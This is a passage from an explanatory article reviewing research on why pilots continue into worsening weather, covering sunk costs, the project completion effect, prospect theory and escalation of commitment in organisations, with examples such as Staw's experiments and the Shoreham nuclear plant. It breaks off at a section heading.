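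*Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight* (2024) reports a contrary result from an experiment in which 36 licensed pilots each flew two simulated trips. On one, the weather worsened along a coast, which tempted pilots into "scud running", or flying low to stay under the cloud. On the other, a layer of cloud spread beneath the aircraft as it crossed a mountain range. Pilots broke the visual flight rules on 42 per cent of the flights. Those who had already flown further were more likely to continue along the coast, but the paper does not report the same effect over the mountains. The pilots who continued tolerated more risk and tended to be more active and better qualified than the rest.

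In a master's thesis, Saxton (2008) tested whether money would make pilots more reluctant to divert from their destination. Forty instrument-rated pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University each flew a simulated 42-minute trip from Daytona Beach to Gainesville, supposedly delivering a liver to a patient. All of them received $25, and half could earn another $20 by reaching Gainesville. The weather began to worsen after either 12 or 30 minutes, and a staged radio failure stopped the pilots from asking to continue on an instrument flight plan. Saxton then measured how long they flew on before diverting, counting anything over 15 minutes as 15.

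| Average minutes flown into worsening weather | Weather worsened at 12 minutes | Weather worsened at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| $20 bonus for arriving | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| No bonus | 7.6 | 8.6 |

Saxton expected the pilots who had a bonus and whose weather worsened late to continue longest, but they continued for the shortest time. The bonus made a significant difference only when the weather worsened early, so neither the bonus nor the timing had a consistent effect.

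Two features of the set-up make the result hard to interpret. Thirty minutes into the 42-minute trip, a pilot had only about 12 minutes left to fly (Saxton puts it at about 15), so a pilot who met the weather late and flew all the way to Gainesville could score lower than one who met it early and did the same. The weather was also fairly mild. Saxton notes that the screen showed better conditions than the settings called for, and visibility never fell below the legal 3 miles, so many of the pilots who continued may have been doing nothing wrong.

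### What could reconcile the experiments

Being far into a flight may affect pilots in two opposite ways. Early on, a pilot who has just had a good forecast may doubt the first signs of bad weather and fly on to see whether it clears. Later, the forecast is out of date, so the pilot trusts the view from the window, and a long spell of steady weather makes a change easier to notice. Saxton uses these ideas, which come from Wiegmann and colleagues, to explain why the early pilots went on longer. Investment and nearness to the destination would have the opposite effect, pushing pilots to continue late in the flight.

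If so, the result should depend on how hard the weather is to read. In ambiguous weather the early pilots go further because they misjudge it, while in plainly bad weather misjudgment matters less and the pull of the destination can show. The difference in who continued gives this some support. Inexperienced pilots went further in 2002, as one would expect if the problem was reading the weather. The pilots who continued in the 2024 experiment were better qualified and more tolerant of risk, which fits the idea that they knew roughly what they were flying into. But these experiments were not designed to be compared, and the coastal weather may not have been any easier to read.

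The measurements also differ. Time flown into bad weather has an upper limit that shrinks as the destination approaches, while a simple choice between continuing and stopping has no such limit. Flying on for a long time may also be less reckless early in a flight. Twelve minutes after take-off, the departure airport is only 12 minutes behind, so a pilot can look at the weather for a while and still have somewhere to land. Five minutes of looking could be more dangerous late in a flight than ten minutes early on.

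A better experiment would use routes of different lengths, as in the table at the start of this section, and give every pilot a fresh forecast shortly before the weather changed.

### Airliners near thunderstorms

Airline pilots also fly through more storms near the airport. *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft* (Rhoda and Pawlak, 1999), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory study for NASA, compared radar tracks of aircraft arriving at Dallas–Fort Worth with weather data for 63 hours on nine thunderstorm days in 1997. Of about 4,300 arriving aircraft, 1,279 met storm cells, for a total of 1,952 encounters. The pilots flew through the cell in 1,310 encounters and went around it in 642.

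"Heavy" weather here means level 3 or above on a six-level scale of rain intensity, the point at which controllers expect pilots to start asking for another route. More than 25 km from the airport, pilots flew through heavy weather in 157 of 611 encounters, or 26 per cent. Within 25 km, they did so in 266 of 297, or 90 per cent. Further out, a statistical model using the weather and the distance from the airport correctly predicted pilots' choices more than 80 per cent of the time. Within 25 km, no measure of the storm's strength helped to predict which pilots would avoid it.

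This is a much bigger difference than any in the simulators, but many things change as an airliner gets close to landing. Rhoda and Pawlak note that there is less room to go around a storm cell without losing one's place in the landing queue, the pilots are busier, their radar picks up more clutter from the ground, and the aircraft may be flying below the most intense part of the storm. Going around a storm also added far more distance close to the airport than further out. Rhoda and Pawlak tested part of the workload explanation by comparing aircraft that had to make sharp turns before landing with those that flew straight in. The two groups flew through heavy weather about equally often (85 and 88 per cent), although the straight-in group had only 16 aircraft.

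Other factors predicted going through as well:

- Pilots flying a route that another aircraft had used in the previous ten minutes went through heavy weather 56 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for those who had nobody just ahead. Within 25 km of the airport, 211 of 220 followers went through.
- Pilots whose flights had already taken at least 15 minutes longer than scheduled went through 51 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the others. The gap was smaller but still there far from the airport, at 39 and 18 per cent.
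- Pilots were more likely to go through after dark. In storms with frequent lightning, they went around 60 per cent of the time by day and 31 per cent at night.

Airlines did not differ significantly. Pilots may be partly justified in following an aircraft ahead, since its safe passage is evidence about the storm, but Rhoda and Pawlak warn that wind shear can build up in the few minutes between aircraft. The effect of delay looks more like schedule pressure, though a late aircraft may also have less fuel to spare for a detour.

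The Dallas data could have helped to separate distance flown from distance left. Flights of very different lengths all end at the same airport, so at 25 km out they have the same distance to go. If investment matters, pilots on long flights should be more likely to fly through storms at that point than pilots on short ones, but Rhoda and Pawlak did not test this.

### Money spent and work completed

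Psychologists have separated these two factors in the laboratory, using business projects instead of flights. In earlier experiments on sunk costs, researchers had told people, for instance, that a project had used 90 per cent of its budget and was 90 per cent complete. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, varied spending and completion independently. People were more willing to invest more money when the project was closer to completion, while the amount already spent made little difference. This is now known as the project completion effect.

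Garland and Conlon (1998), in *Too Close to Quit*, proposed that as a project nears completion, finishing it replaces the original goal, such as making a profit. Moon (2001), in *Looking Forward and Looking Back*, later found that both the money already spent and the degree of completion influenced people's decisions.

A nearly finished project may be worth finishing on its merits, like the earlier project with $10,000 of its budget left. To show a bias, an experiment has to hold the remaining cost and expected return fixed and vary only how complete the project appears to be.

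The last tenth of one of these projects may cost about a tenth of the total, but much of the danger in a flight into bad weather comes during the descent and landing. The cargo crew in the earlier example faces the same 1 in 100 risk of running off the runway whether it has 20 miles left to fly or 200. Being closer reduces only the fuel and time still needed, which were always a smaller concern than that risk.

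## Sunk costs and loss framing

The sunk-cost effect is a greater tendency to continue with something after putting money, effort or time into it. It has a long research history separate from that of the completion effect. The tendency is a mistake by the forward-looking standard, which counts only what can still happen, though some economists and philosophers defend the tendency.

### Theatre tickets and a radar-proof plane

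Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested the effect with real money at a university theatre. The first 60 people to ask for a season ticket paid a randomly assigned price of $15, $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Everyone could see the plays at no further cost, so the price should not have affected how often they went.

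Arkes and Blumer's ticket experiment is thin evidence for such a well-known result. They dropped six people who had bought as couples, which left fewer than 20 in each group. The differences in attendance barely reached significance and disappeared over the last five plays. The larger discount did not reduce attendance more than the smaller one, and some buyers may have taken any discount as a sign that the plays were not very good.

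Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million on developing a plane that radar could not detect. With the project 90 per cent complete, a rival started selling a faster and more economical plane. Of 48 students, 41 (85 per cent) said they would spend the last tenth of the budget anyway. Other students considered starting the same project from scratch for $1 million, with the rival plane already on the market, and only 10 of 60 (17 per cent) said they would do so. Those students might have suspected that a $1 million plane would be shoddy, so Arkes and Blumer raised the price to $10 million for another group, and again 10 of 60 agreed.

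The completion effect could explain part of this gap, since the first plane was also nearly finished. But in a repeat of the experiment, students who had "spent" the money put the plane's chance of success at 41 per cent on average, against 34 per cent for the others. Past investment may therefore affect how people assess a situation as well as what they choose. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led to the decision or followed from it. The visibility estimates in the Illinois simulator have the same problem.

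Another of their questions is less convincing evidence of a sunk-cost effect. Students imagined having bought two ski trips for the same weekend, one for $100 and a more enjoyable one for $50, and 33 of 61 chose the $100 trip. But when a different group imagined winning a radio contest and choosing a free trip to one of the two places, 44 of 86 chose the one worth $100. Nobody in that group had spent anything, so some people may have assumed that the expensive trip was better.

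Arkes and Blumer attribute the sunk cost effect to people's desire not to appear wasteful. They asked students to imagine having two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and one for $5, and having to throw one away. Most had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only two the $3 one. An aversion to waste can also stop people spending. Of the students who imagined having just bought delivery trucks, 77 per cent would buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent printing press for $10,000. Only 53 per cent would if they had just bought a new press, although the competitor's press offered the same percentage improvement in speed in both cases. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* later retested three studies on waste by Arkes and replicated two.

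For a pilot, turning back can make the fuel and the morning seem wasted.

### How large the effect is

Garland (1990) found that people became steadily more willing to fund a project as the share of its budget already spent rose. Later work with Newport suggested that people respond to the share rather than the absolute amount, so having spent $900 out of $1,000 might influence them about as much as having spent $9 million out of $10 million. Because projects usually get closer to completion as spending rises, Garland and Conlon later separated the effects of the two.

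Cohen's d measures the size of an effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation* (Wang and Keil, 2005) combined 20 experiments and found a large effect, though its size varied between experiments by more than chance would explain. A later meta-analysis of about 100 results found an average d of 0.50. The average was 0.58 for using something already paid for and 0.44 for putting more money into a project, but the difference was not statistically significant.

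Published averages may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, put one sunk-cost question to more than 6,300 people in 36 samples. Participants imagined having a ticket to see their favourite football team on a freezing day, and rated how likely they were to go. Those who imagined having paid for the ticket gave higher ratings than those who imagined getting it free (d = 0.27). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the paid ticket would give the higher rating about 58 per cent of the time. The difference was statistically significant in only half of the samples.

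Pilots mostly invest time, and an influential 2001 study by Soman suggested that people can ignore time they have already spent. Petrov, Chan and colleagues repeated the study with 821 Americans in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023). When participants chose between two projects, the sunk cost effect was at least as large for time (0.32) as for money (0.23), on a scale from 0 to 1.

Most of these experiments ask about imaginary money. *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022) found the usual effect in hypothetical versions, but when the stakes were real, people who had made a larger first investment were *less* likely to continue. Other research with real stakes does find the effect. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), people worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for one that was better in every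 respect, and 23 per cent refused. About a third of that came from the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because you own it. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* covers 166,000 online auctions in which every bid costs money that the bidder never gets back. The sellers' average profit margin was over 50 per cent, which is consistent with bidders being reluctant to quit after spending money. Bidders learned to correct this, but slowly.

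Susceptibility to the sunk-cost effect is probably not a stable personal trait. In *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025), 395 people responded to a set of the standard stories, and those who honoured sunk costs in one were not much more likely to do so in another. The stories' reliability as a single scale was between 0.14 and 0.57, below the 0.7 minimum psychologists usually want. An airline probably could not use these stories to screen out captains who press on with failing plans.

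### Prospect theory and the cost of diverting

Arkes and Blumer also used an explanation that the economist Richard Thaler had based on prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. Prospect theory describes how people choose when the outcome is uncertain. Its main idea is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which may be what they have now or what they expected to have. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman gave the value of a gain or loss of x dollars as:

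v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The 2.25 means a loss feels a bit more than twice as bad as an equal gain feels good. The 0.88 means each further dollar matters slightly less than the one before. Losing $200 is therefore less than twice as bad as losing $100, so a person would rather take a 50% chance of losing $200 than lose $100 for certain. For the same reason, a person would rather gain $100 for certain than take a 50% chance of gaining $200.

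Suppose diverting will cost a pilot $600 for a hotel, a hire car and a lost day's work. Continuing gives the pilot an even chance of arriving at no extra cost and an even chance of having to land in a field, which would cost $1,250. The average cost of continuing is $625, so diverting is slightly better, even ignoring the risk of injury.

| Reference point | Value of diverting | Value of continuing | Choice |
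|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving as planned | Certain loss of $600: −627 | Even chance of losing $1,250: −598 | Continue |
| Ending up in the field | Certain gain of $650: +299 | Even chance of gaining $1,250: +266 | Divert |

The dollar amounts are the same in both rows, and only the pilot's starting point differs. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which strengthens both preferences when the odds are even.

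Past spending affects decisions when people fail to reset their reference point. Someone who has not won or lost anything will normally refuse an even bet to win or lose $100, because the loss would hurt more than the win would please. After losing $100, the same person will take the bet if they still measure from where they started, since winning would bring them back to zero. Arkes and Blumer cite a 1956 finding that bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors have lost money.

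A larger sunk cost does not always lead to more risk-taking, though. If the pilot also counts $2,000 already spent on the trip as a loss, diverting is worth −2,277 and continuing −2,289. On the value function alone, the pilot now diverts, because neither choice can recover the $2,000 and the curve is flatter at larger losses. Thaler got a different result by counting pleasures and losses separately. If a football game is just enjoyable enough to make up for sitting through a blizzard, someone who has already paid for a ticket and counts the price as a loss will go, because the blizzard adds less pain to that loss while the game is as enjoyable as ever. The prediction therefore depends on how people keep their mental accounts, which the value function does not specify.

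### How pilots see the choice

Some aviation training courses compare a pilot who flies on into cloud to a gambler trying to win back losses. The comparison holds only if the pilot sees diverting as a loss. O'Hare and Smitheram (1995), in *"Pressing On" Into Deteriorating Conditions*, investigated this with a hypothetical cross-country flight. According to Wiegmann and Goh, pilots were less likely to continue when the wording of the options encouraged them to see diverting as a gain and flying into bad weather as a loss, but the effect did not appear when pilots framed the choice in their own way.

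Writers who cite the study often mention only the first result. The second, as Wiegmann and Goh summarize it, can be read in two ways. The pilots' own frames may not have affected their choices, which would be evidence against prospect theory as an explanation for pressing on. Or few pilots may have thought of diverting as a gain without prompting, in which case the theory could still be right and reminding pilots what they gain by diverting might help. Wiegmann and Goh did not test framing in their own simulator study, so it does not show which reading is correct.

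Outside aviation, it is well established that the wording people are given affects their choices. Klein and colleagues also repeated Tversky and Kahneman's question about a disease expected to kill 600 people, in which participants choose between a certain result and a gamble. People are more willing to gamble when the question describes the results as deaths than as lives saved. The effect size was 0.60, about half the original 1.13 but more than twice that of the football ticket. It seems likely that a dispatcher's or passenger's wording could influence a pilot, but the result does not show how a pilot flying alone will frame a diversion.

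### Is it a mistake to honour sunk costs?

The standard argument against honouring sunk costs is that a choice should depend only on its consequences, and nothing we do now can change what we have already spent. Most defenders of the practice accept both claims but say that past spending is connected to the consequences in some way.

Past spending could be evidence of a project's quality. People tend to put more into projects they have good reason to believe in, so if they later forget the reasons but remember the amount, they can use it to help judge the project. In *Mnemonomics* (2011), Baliga and Ely showed that letting past spending influence the decision to continue can be the best policy for an investor with this kind of limited memory. But this only works if the original judgment was sound and the person has really forgotten the reasons. A pilot two hours into a flight still knows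 why the flight seemed like a good idea, and can see that the weather has changed since.

Time spent can also be evidence about the future. Arkes and Blumer discuss someone waiting for a bus, who is more likely to be picked up soon the longer they have waited. If buses come every 20 minutes, a person who has waited 15 will wait at most another five. But if there was a 10 per cent chance at the start that the buses were not running, that chance is now about 31 per cent, because a running bus would probably have come by now. A long wait can be a reason to continue or to give up, depending on what could have gone wrong.

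Reputation is a more practical defence. Other people may think less of someone who abandons projects, and if they do, stopping has a real future cost. The forward-looking standard already includes that cost, so this is a reason to continue but not a reason to count the money. The reasoning is also less attractive when someone else carries the risk. A captain who lands in a storm to avoid looking indecisive is protecting a reputation with the passengers' lives. Nor is it clear that an audience makes people more persistent, as the people in the 2025 reliability study who imagined deciding for someone else as well said they were *less* willing to honour sunk costs. (The researchers did not trust their own scale enough to draw a conclusion from that.)

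In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), the philosopher Robert Nozick points out that the sunk cost effect can help with self-control. Someone who wants to see more plays, but knows they will feel like staying at home on the night, can buy tickets in advance and rely on their dislike of wasting money to get them out of the door. This works when the earlier judgment is better than the later one, as it may be for plays and exercise. In deteriorating weather, a pilot's later judgment is usually better because the pilot has by then seen the weather.

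People may learn more from finishing what they start, as some argue, but the value of the lesson does not depend on how much they have already spent. The chance to learn is therefore no reason to treat a project that has cost $1 million differently from an otherwise identical one that has cost $10,000. Flying is also a bad place to learn this way, because pressing on usually ends safely.

Thomas Kelly rejects the first premise. In *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004), he argues that a person can reasonably care about past sacrifices not having been in vain. People make this argument about wars. Nothing can bring back the dead, but whether they died for something seems to depend partly on what happens next. Eyster (2002), in *Rationalizing the Past*, models a related preference for acting in ways that make one's earlier choices look right. This preference can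 also produce an "unsunk-cost effect", in which someone who did too little before keeps doing too little.

If people really prefer not to let past spending go to waste, it is hard to call acting on that preference inconsistent. One can still ask whether they would endorse it on reflection, and whether it is worth what they give up for it. I doubt many pilots would accept even a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying to keep $80 of already burned fuel from going to waste.

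### Pigeons

Arkes and Ayton (1999) argued that animals don't honour sunk costs, and that adults do because they overapply a learned rule against waste. Navarro and Fantino (2005), in *The Sunk Cost Effect in Pigeons and Humans*, found that pigeons can honour sunk costs too. Their pigeons pecked a key for food without knowing how many pecks a trial would take. Half the trials took 10 pecks, and the others took 40, 80 or 160. Pecking a second key ended the trial and started a new one. After 10 pecks without food, finishing the trial would take another 70 on average, while a bird that always gave up at this point would need only about 20 pecks to get food.

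Most of the pigeons kept pecking, but they were much more likely to give up when a change in the display signaled that the trial had become a long one. Pigeons have no reputation to protect and presumably don't worry about appearing wasteful, so these motives can't explain all persistence after an investment. The birds seem to have had trouble noticing that conditions had changed, which is also a leading explanation for why pilots fly on into gradually worsening weather.

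### Sellers who foresee their own bias

Kawase and Nakayoshi (2026), in *Sequential Selling with Sunk Cost Bias*, showed mathematically that the harm from the bias depends on what people expect of their future selves. In their model, a seller gets one offer a day for something like a used car and pays a holding cost of c for each day of waiting. By day t the seller has spent c(t − 1) on waiting, and selling then feels worse than it should by λc(t − 1), where λ is the strength of the bias.

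A seller they call naive expects to feel equally bad about that money whether the sale happens today or later. The penalty appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, as K did in the earlier formula, so this seller does as well as an unbiased one. An optimistic seller feels the penalty today but expects to be free of it tomorrow, so waiting always looks better than it is. A sophisticated seller knows the penalty will grow with each day's cost and sells too early to avoid the increase.

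In their example, the sale must happen within 12 days, waiting costs $1 a day, λ is 1, and each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $8. The naive seller accepts anything above about $4 on most days and makes $5.00 on average. The sophisticated seller settles for about $2.34 and makes $4.76. The optimistic seller starts by accepting $4 but raises the minimum by about a dollar each day. From day 6 the minimum is higher than any possible offer, so the seller has to wait until the last day and take whatever is offered. This seller makes only $3.12 on average.

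A flight is closer to an earlier model, *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (2021), in which the reward comes only at the end and the cost of each step can vary. Kawase and Nakayoshi report that in this model the optimistic person's losses can grow exponentially with the number of steps, while the sophisticated person never loses more than a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of the reward. Both papers are theoretical, so they do not show which type is most common. For the optimistic seller, Kawase and Nakayoshi recommend time-limited offers and fees that rise with each day of waiting, which make it harder to believe that stopping will be easier tomorrow.

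## Escalation of commitment in organisations

Most sunk-cost experiments give one person a single choice, with no job at stake. In a company, the manager who decides whether to continue a failing project is often the one who started it, and bosses and colleagues will see the decision. Researchers on escalation of commitment study how these conditions affect the decision.

Barry Staw, an American organisational psychologist, began the research on escalation of commitment in the 1970s, with the Vietnam War as his main example. *Early termination of failing projects* (Meyer, 2012) reproduces part of a memo that George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote to President Johnson in July 1965. Johnson sent the troops despite Ball's warning that once the United States had taken heavy casualties, it could not "without national humiliation" stop short of its full objectives.

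Staw later defined an escalation situation as one in which people have already suffered losses, can either persist or withdraw, and are unsure what either choice will lead to. There must also be negative feedback, meaning some sign that the project is doing worse than expected. Uncertainty is essential because few people would fund a project they knew would fail. Meyer cites a 1984 finding by Northcraft and Wolf that escalation stops being a problem when the financial information is clear-cut. Uncertainty also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a particular decision to continue was a mistake.

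### Staw's experiment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Staw gave 240 undergraduates a case about a company with falling profits. Half of them played the financial executive who had to put $10 million of research money into one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Staw gave them ten years of figures and told them to choose the division with the better prospects. They then learned, at random, either that the chosen division had recovered over the next five years while the other kept declining, or the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked.

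The other participants started at this last step. They read that a different executive had made the first choice, saw the same kinds of results, and divided the same $20 million. The table shows the average amount each group gave to the division that had received the first $10 million.

| | Division had done badly | Division had done well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant had chosen it | $13.07 million | $9.18 million | +$3.89 million |
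| Someone else had chosen it | $9.43 million | $8.35 million | +$1.08 million |

Compared with good results, bad results raised funding by $3.89 million among people who had made the first choice and by $1.08 million among those who had inherited it. The main result is this $2.81 million interaction between responsibility and outcome. After good results, the two groups differed by only $0.83 million, which suggests that people were not simply favouring whatever they had picked.

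Staw's explanation was self-justification. People whose decision has turned out badly want to show themselves as much as others that it was right, and investing more in the division gives them another chance to do so.

The case doesn't contain enough information to determine how much the failing division deserved. Even people who had not made the first decision gave it nearly half the money, which may be sensible, since a struggling division can have more use for research than a healthy one. The sign of bias is that people given the same figures allocated different amounts depending on whether they had made the first decision themselves.

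*Preference-Based Escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) offers another explanation for the gap. People who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one, while perhaps half of those who inherited one would have preferred the other. If the inheritors who agreed with the first choice also gave $13.07 million, the inheritors' average of $9.43 million would mean that those who disagreed gave about $5.8 million. On this account, people aren't trying to justify their earlier choice. The explanation fits the results after good news less well, because a preference for the division should have shown up there too.

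### Whether the result holds up

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Economics and Business Review*, repeated the experiment online with 365 Polish speakers, about 1.5 times Staw's sample. Participants gave more money to a division that had done well, the opposite of Staw's pattern, and this did not significantly depend on who had made the first choice (interaction p = 0.70). Only 40 people chose the easiest option, splitting the money equally, so boredom is an unlikely explanation.

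The researchers who failed to replicate Staw's result had left out one of his steps, in which people wrote a short justification of their first choice. They dropped it because writing about a decision also improves memory of the case, which would make the result harder to interpret. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), which repeated Staw's design with a language model, reports that his participants had also put their names on every page. If self-justification is the mechanism, these steps may have produced much of the effect. The failed replication could therefore mean that the effect needs a strong sense of responsibility, or that it was never as large as Staw reported.

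The other evidence is also mixed. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, ran only the condition in which Staw's participants had escalated most, and saw no escalation. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but that it could occur without either. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the methods of experimental economics and found that participants responded differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the first investment themselves. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reported partial support. Responsibility probably increases escalation under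 some conditions, but a manager who inherits a project may still escalate.

The best evidence for self-justification concerns how people interpret information. Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that participants who were responsible for the first decision judged the information they had gathered as more favourable to reinvesting than others did. This difference explained part of the responsibility effect. These participants resemble the pilots in the Illinois simulator who continued and overestimated the visibility. A manager may sincerely believe that the project is sound, in which case asking them to review it more carefully is unlikely to help much.

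Professional basketball is a rare case outside the laboratory in which a project's performance can be measured independently of the people running it. Staw and Hoang showed in 1995 that American teams gave more playing time to players they had drafted early, even after allowing for how well those players performed. An early pick may still reflect something the statistics miss, such as a young player's potential. Camerer and Weber reanalysed the data in 1999 with better controls for this and found that the effect was smaller but remained.

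### Looking consistent to other people

A manager might also persist to protect their reputation. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) tested whether persisting helps a manager's reputation by asking 429 Americans to judge a chief executive who had finished 90 per cent of a product when a competitor launched a better one. People rated the executive who spent the rest of the money on it as having more integrity and goodwill than one who stopped. They also rated the persisting executive slightly higher on ability, but that difference could have been due to chance.

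In a second experiment, 602 people could send some of their own money to someone they believed had made one of these choices. The researchers would triple the amount sent, and the recipient would decide how much to return. Participants sent 60 per cent of their money to those who had continued and 47 per cent to those who had stopped. This greater trust was partly deserved: when 1,589 other people made the business decision and then took the recipient's role, those who had continued chose to return 35 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for those who had stopped.

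Umphres (2020), one of Dorison's co-authors, reported in a dissertation that people who continued after an investment were also seen as more competent and warm, and that the pattern reversed when there had been no earlier investment. So observers reward sticking with something rather than investing itself.

If managers were consciously playing to this audience, they should escalate more when people are watching. Dorison and colleagues found that the odds of continuing were about 5 per cent higher when the choice was public, an estimate consistent with no effect. They suggest that people have internalised what others would think, so they act the same in private. This may be true, but people with no social motive would also act the same in public and private, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

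Other researchers do find that an audience increases persistence. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports two experiments with a task in which stopping wasted nothing, so an aversion to waste could not explain persistence. People were more likely to carry on after either they or a partner had invested effort. They also persisted more when they believed the partner could see their decision, though the researchers had not predicted this.

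In *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Milan, Mattei (2026) argues that social pressure shapes sunk-cost behaviour more than cognitive bias does. The evidence comes from three preregistered studies, which also used waste-free designs. Persistence faded when there was no audience and no obligation to anyone. Mattei also found that voters reward decision-makers who stay committed.

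The two sets of results may differ because of who was watching. Dorison's observers were strangers who had put nothing into the project, whereas the person deciding may owe something to a partner who has worked on the task. Most people in organisations have partners like this, so Mattei's setting is probably closer to the workplace. But an audience can't be necessary for all persistence, since the pigeons in the earlier experiment persisted without one.

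### When the manager knows more than the owner

Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989) offered an explanation of escalation that doesn't assume bias. A manager often knows more about a project than the company's owners do, and stopping it reveals to the owners that the original decision was poor.

Suppose a project needs another $2 million and has a 20 per cent chance of being worth $5 million. Continuing loses the company $1 million on average. If the manager stops the project, the owners will learn that it failed and the manager will lose a promotion worth $100,000. If the manager continues, the project has an 80 per cent chance of failing, but the manager has an even chance of moving to another job before then and avoiding the loss. The manager's expected loss from continuing is $40,000 (0.8 × 0.5 × $100,000), so the manager is $60,000 better off continuing.

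A manager who continues a failing project because they gain by hiding bad news is not making an error, and a course on sunk costs would not stop them. *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, a review of failing computer projects by Desai and Chulkov, separates this rational escalation from the irrational kind. Rational escalation is an incentive problem, so the remedy is to change what the manager gains by hiding bad news.

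Private information can't explain Staw's result, because his students had no owners to deceive and no careers in the company. That explanation fits better with the bank lending records examined in *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002). Lenders rated each borrower's risk, and if a rating became bad enough, the bank monitored the loan more closely or gave it to another lender. Both measures reduced escalation, as the bank intended. But lenders also became unwilling to admit that a borrower had deteriorated, because they would then face extra monitoring or lose the client. As a result, some loans that should have triggered the bank's response never did.

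The rating was the weak point because the lender supplied it. A missed payment would be harder to hide, but it comes later, when there is less left to save.

Changing the decision-maker, another common recommendation, has only limited support. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested it in a working organisation because most of the earlier evidence came from students. They found conditional support for having different people make the first decision and the later ones. A new manager also lacks some of the old one's knowledge of the project, which could make the later decisions worse.

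### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company set out in 1965 to build a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, east of New York City. *Vicarious entrapment* gives the original estimate as $70 million, with the plant due to open in 1973. The company eventually spent more than $6 billion, about 85 times the estimate, while US consumer prices roughly quadrupled. The plant never operated commercially.

Staw sorted the causes of escalation into five classes, which Meyer lists as project, psychological, social, organisational and contextual. In a 1993 case study of Shoreham, Jerry Ross and Staw showed how these can take over from one another. At first the economics looked good because the company expected electricity demand to keep growing. Later, the managers' reputations and careers were tied to the plant. By the 1980s the company had invested so much in the plant that abandoning it might have bankrupted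 the company.

This last reason isn't quite a sunk-cost fallacy. Writing off $5 billion only acknowledges a loss that has already happened, but a bankruptcy would bring new costs. Regulators also generally let a utility charge its customers for a plant only once it is running, so finishing Shoreham could be worth far more to the company than to Long Island.

Politics eventually made the plant almost impossible to open. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear plants needed an evacuation plan, and in 1983 the surrounding county concluded that it could not evacuate people safely and refused to take part in one. The company kept going for another six years. In 1989 it agreed to give up the plant to the state for one dollar, and the state let it raise electricity prices to recover much of the cost. The managers may have been just as attached to Shoreham as before, but the company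 could now afford to quit. We can't tell from one case how often organisations quit for this reason.

Repeated overruns can also trap a manager who ignores sunk costs completely. Suppose a finished plant will be worth $1 billion, and each time the manager asks, the engineers say that another $400 million will complete it. By the forward-looking standard, the manager should continue every time. After three rounds, the company has spent $1.2 billion, the plant is still unfinished, and the engineers again estimate $400 million. The manager is right to ignore the money already spent, but wrong to trust the fourth estimate as much as the first, because the three earlier failures are good evidence that it is also too low.

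An overrun doesn't prove that a project should stop, either. Meyer gives the example of Amsterdam's North–South metro line, which by 2009 the city expected to cost more than twice its budget. An investigating committee found that the council should never have approved it, but the council carried on, and the line opened in 2018. The committee had considered the line's whole cost, while the council in 2009 had to consider only the remaining cost and the expense of abandoning half-built tunnels under a city.

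### How the explanations compare

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles, 2012) pooled more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already put in more money or time. This agrees with the sunk-cost research. It also counts against any explanation that depends purely on the manager's incentives or audience, since many of the studies had neither.

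Sleesman and colleagues concluded that researchers had concentrated on the features of projects and the psychology of individuals, and had neglected social and structural causes. They therefore could not test these causes as well as the others. The weak support they found for them is little evidence of how much they matter in a real company.

The type of evidence also favours psychological explanations. Meyer points out that most of the experiments describe a simple project at a single moment to people who don't manage projects for a living. Political support and closing costs, which seem to have mattered so much at Shoreham, are hard to include in a two-page scenario. Averages of published results may also be too high, as with the sunk-cost effect.

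### Doing something and doing nothing

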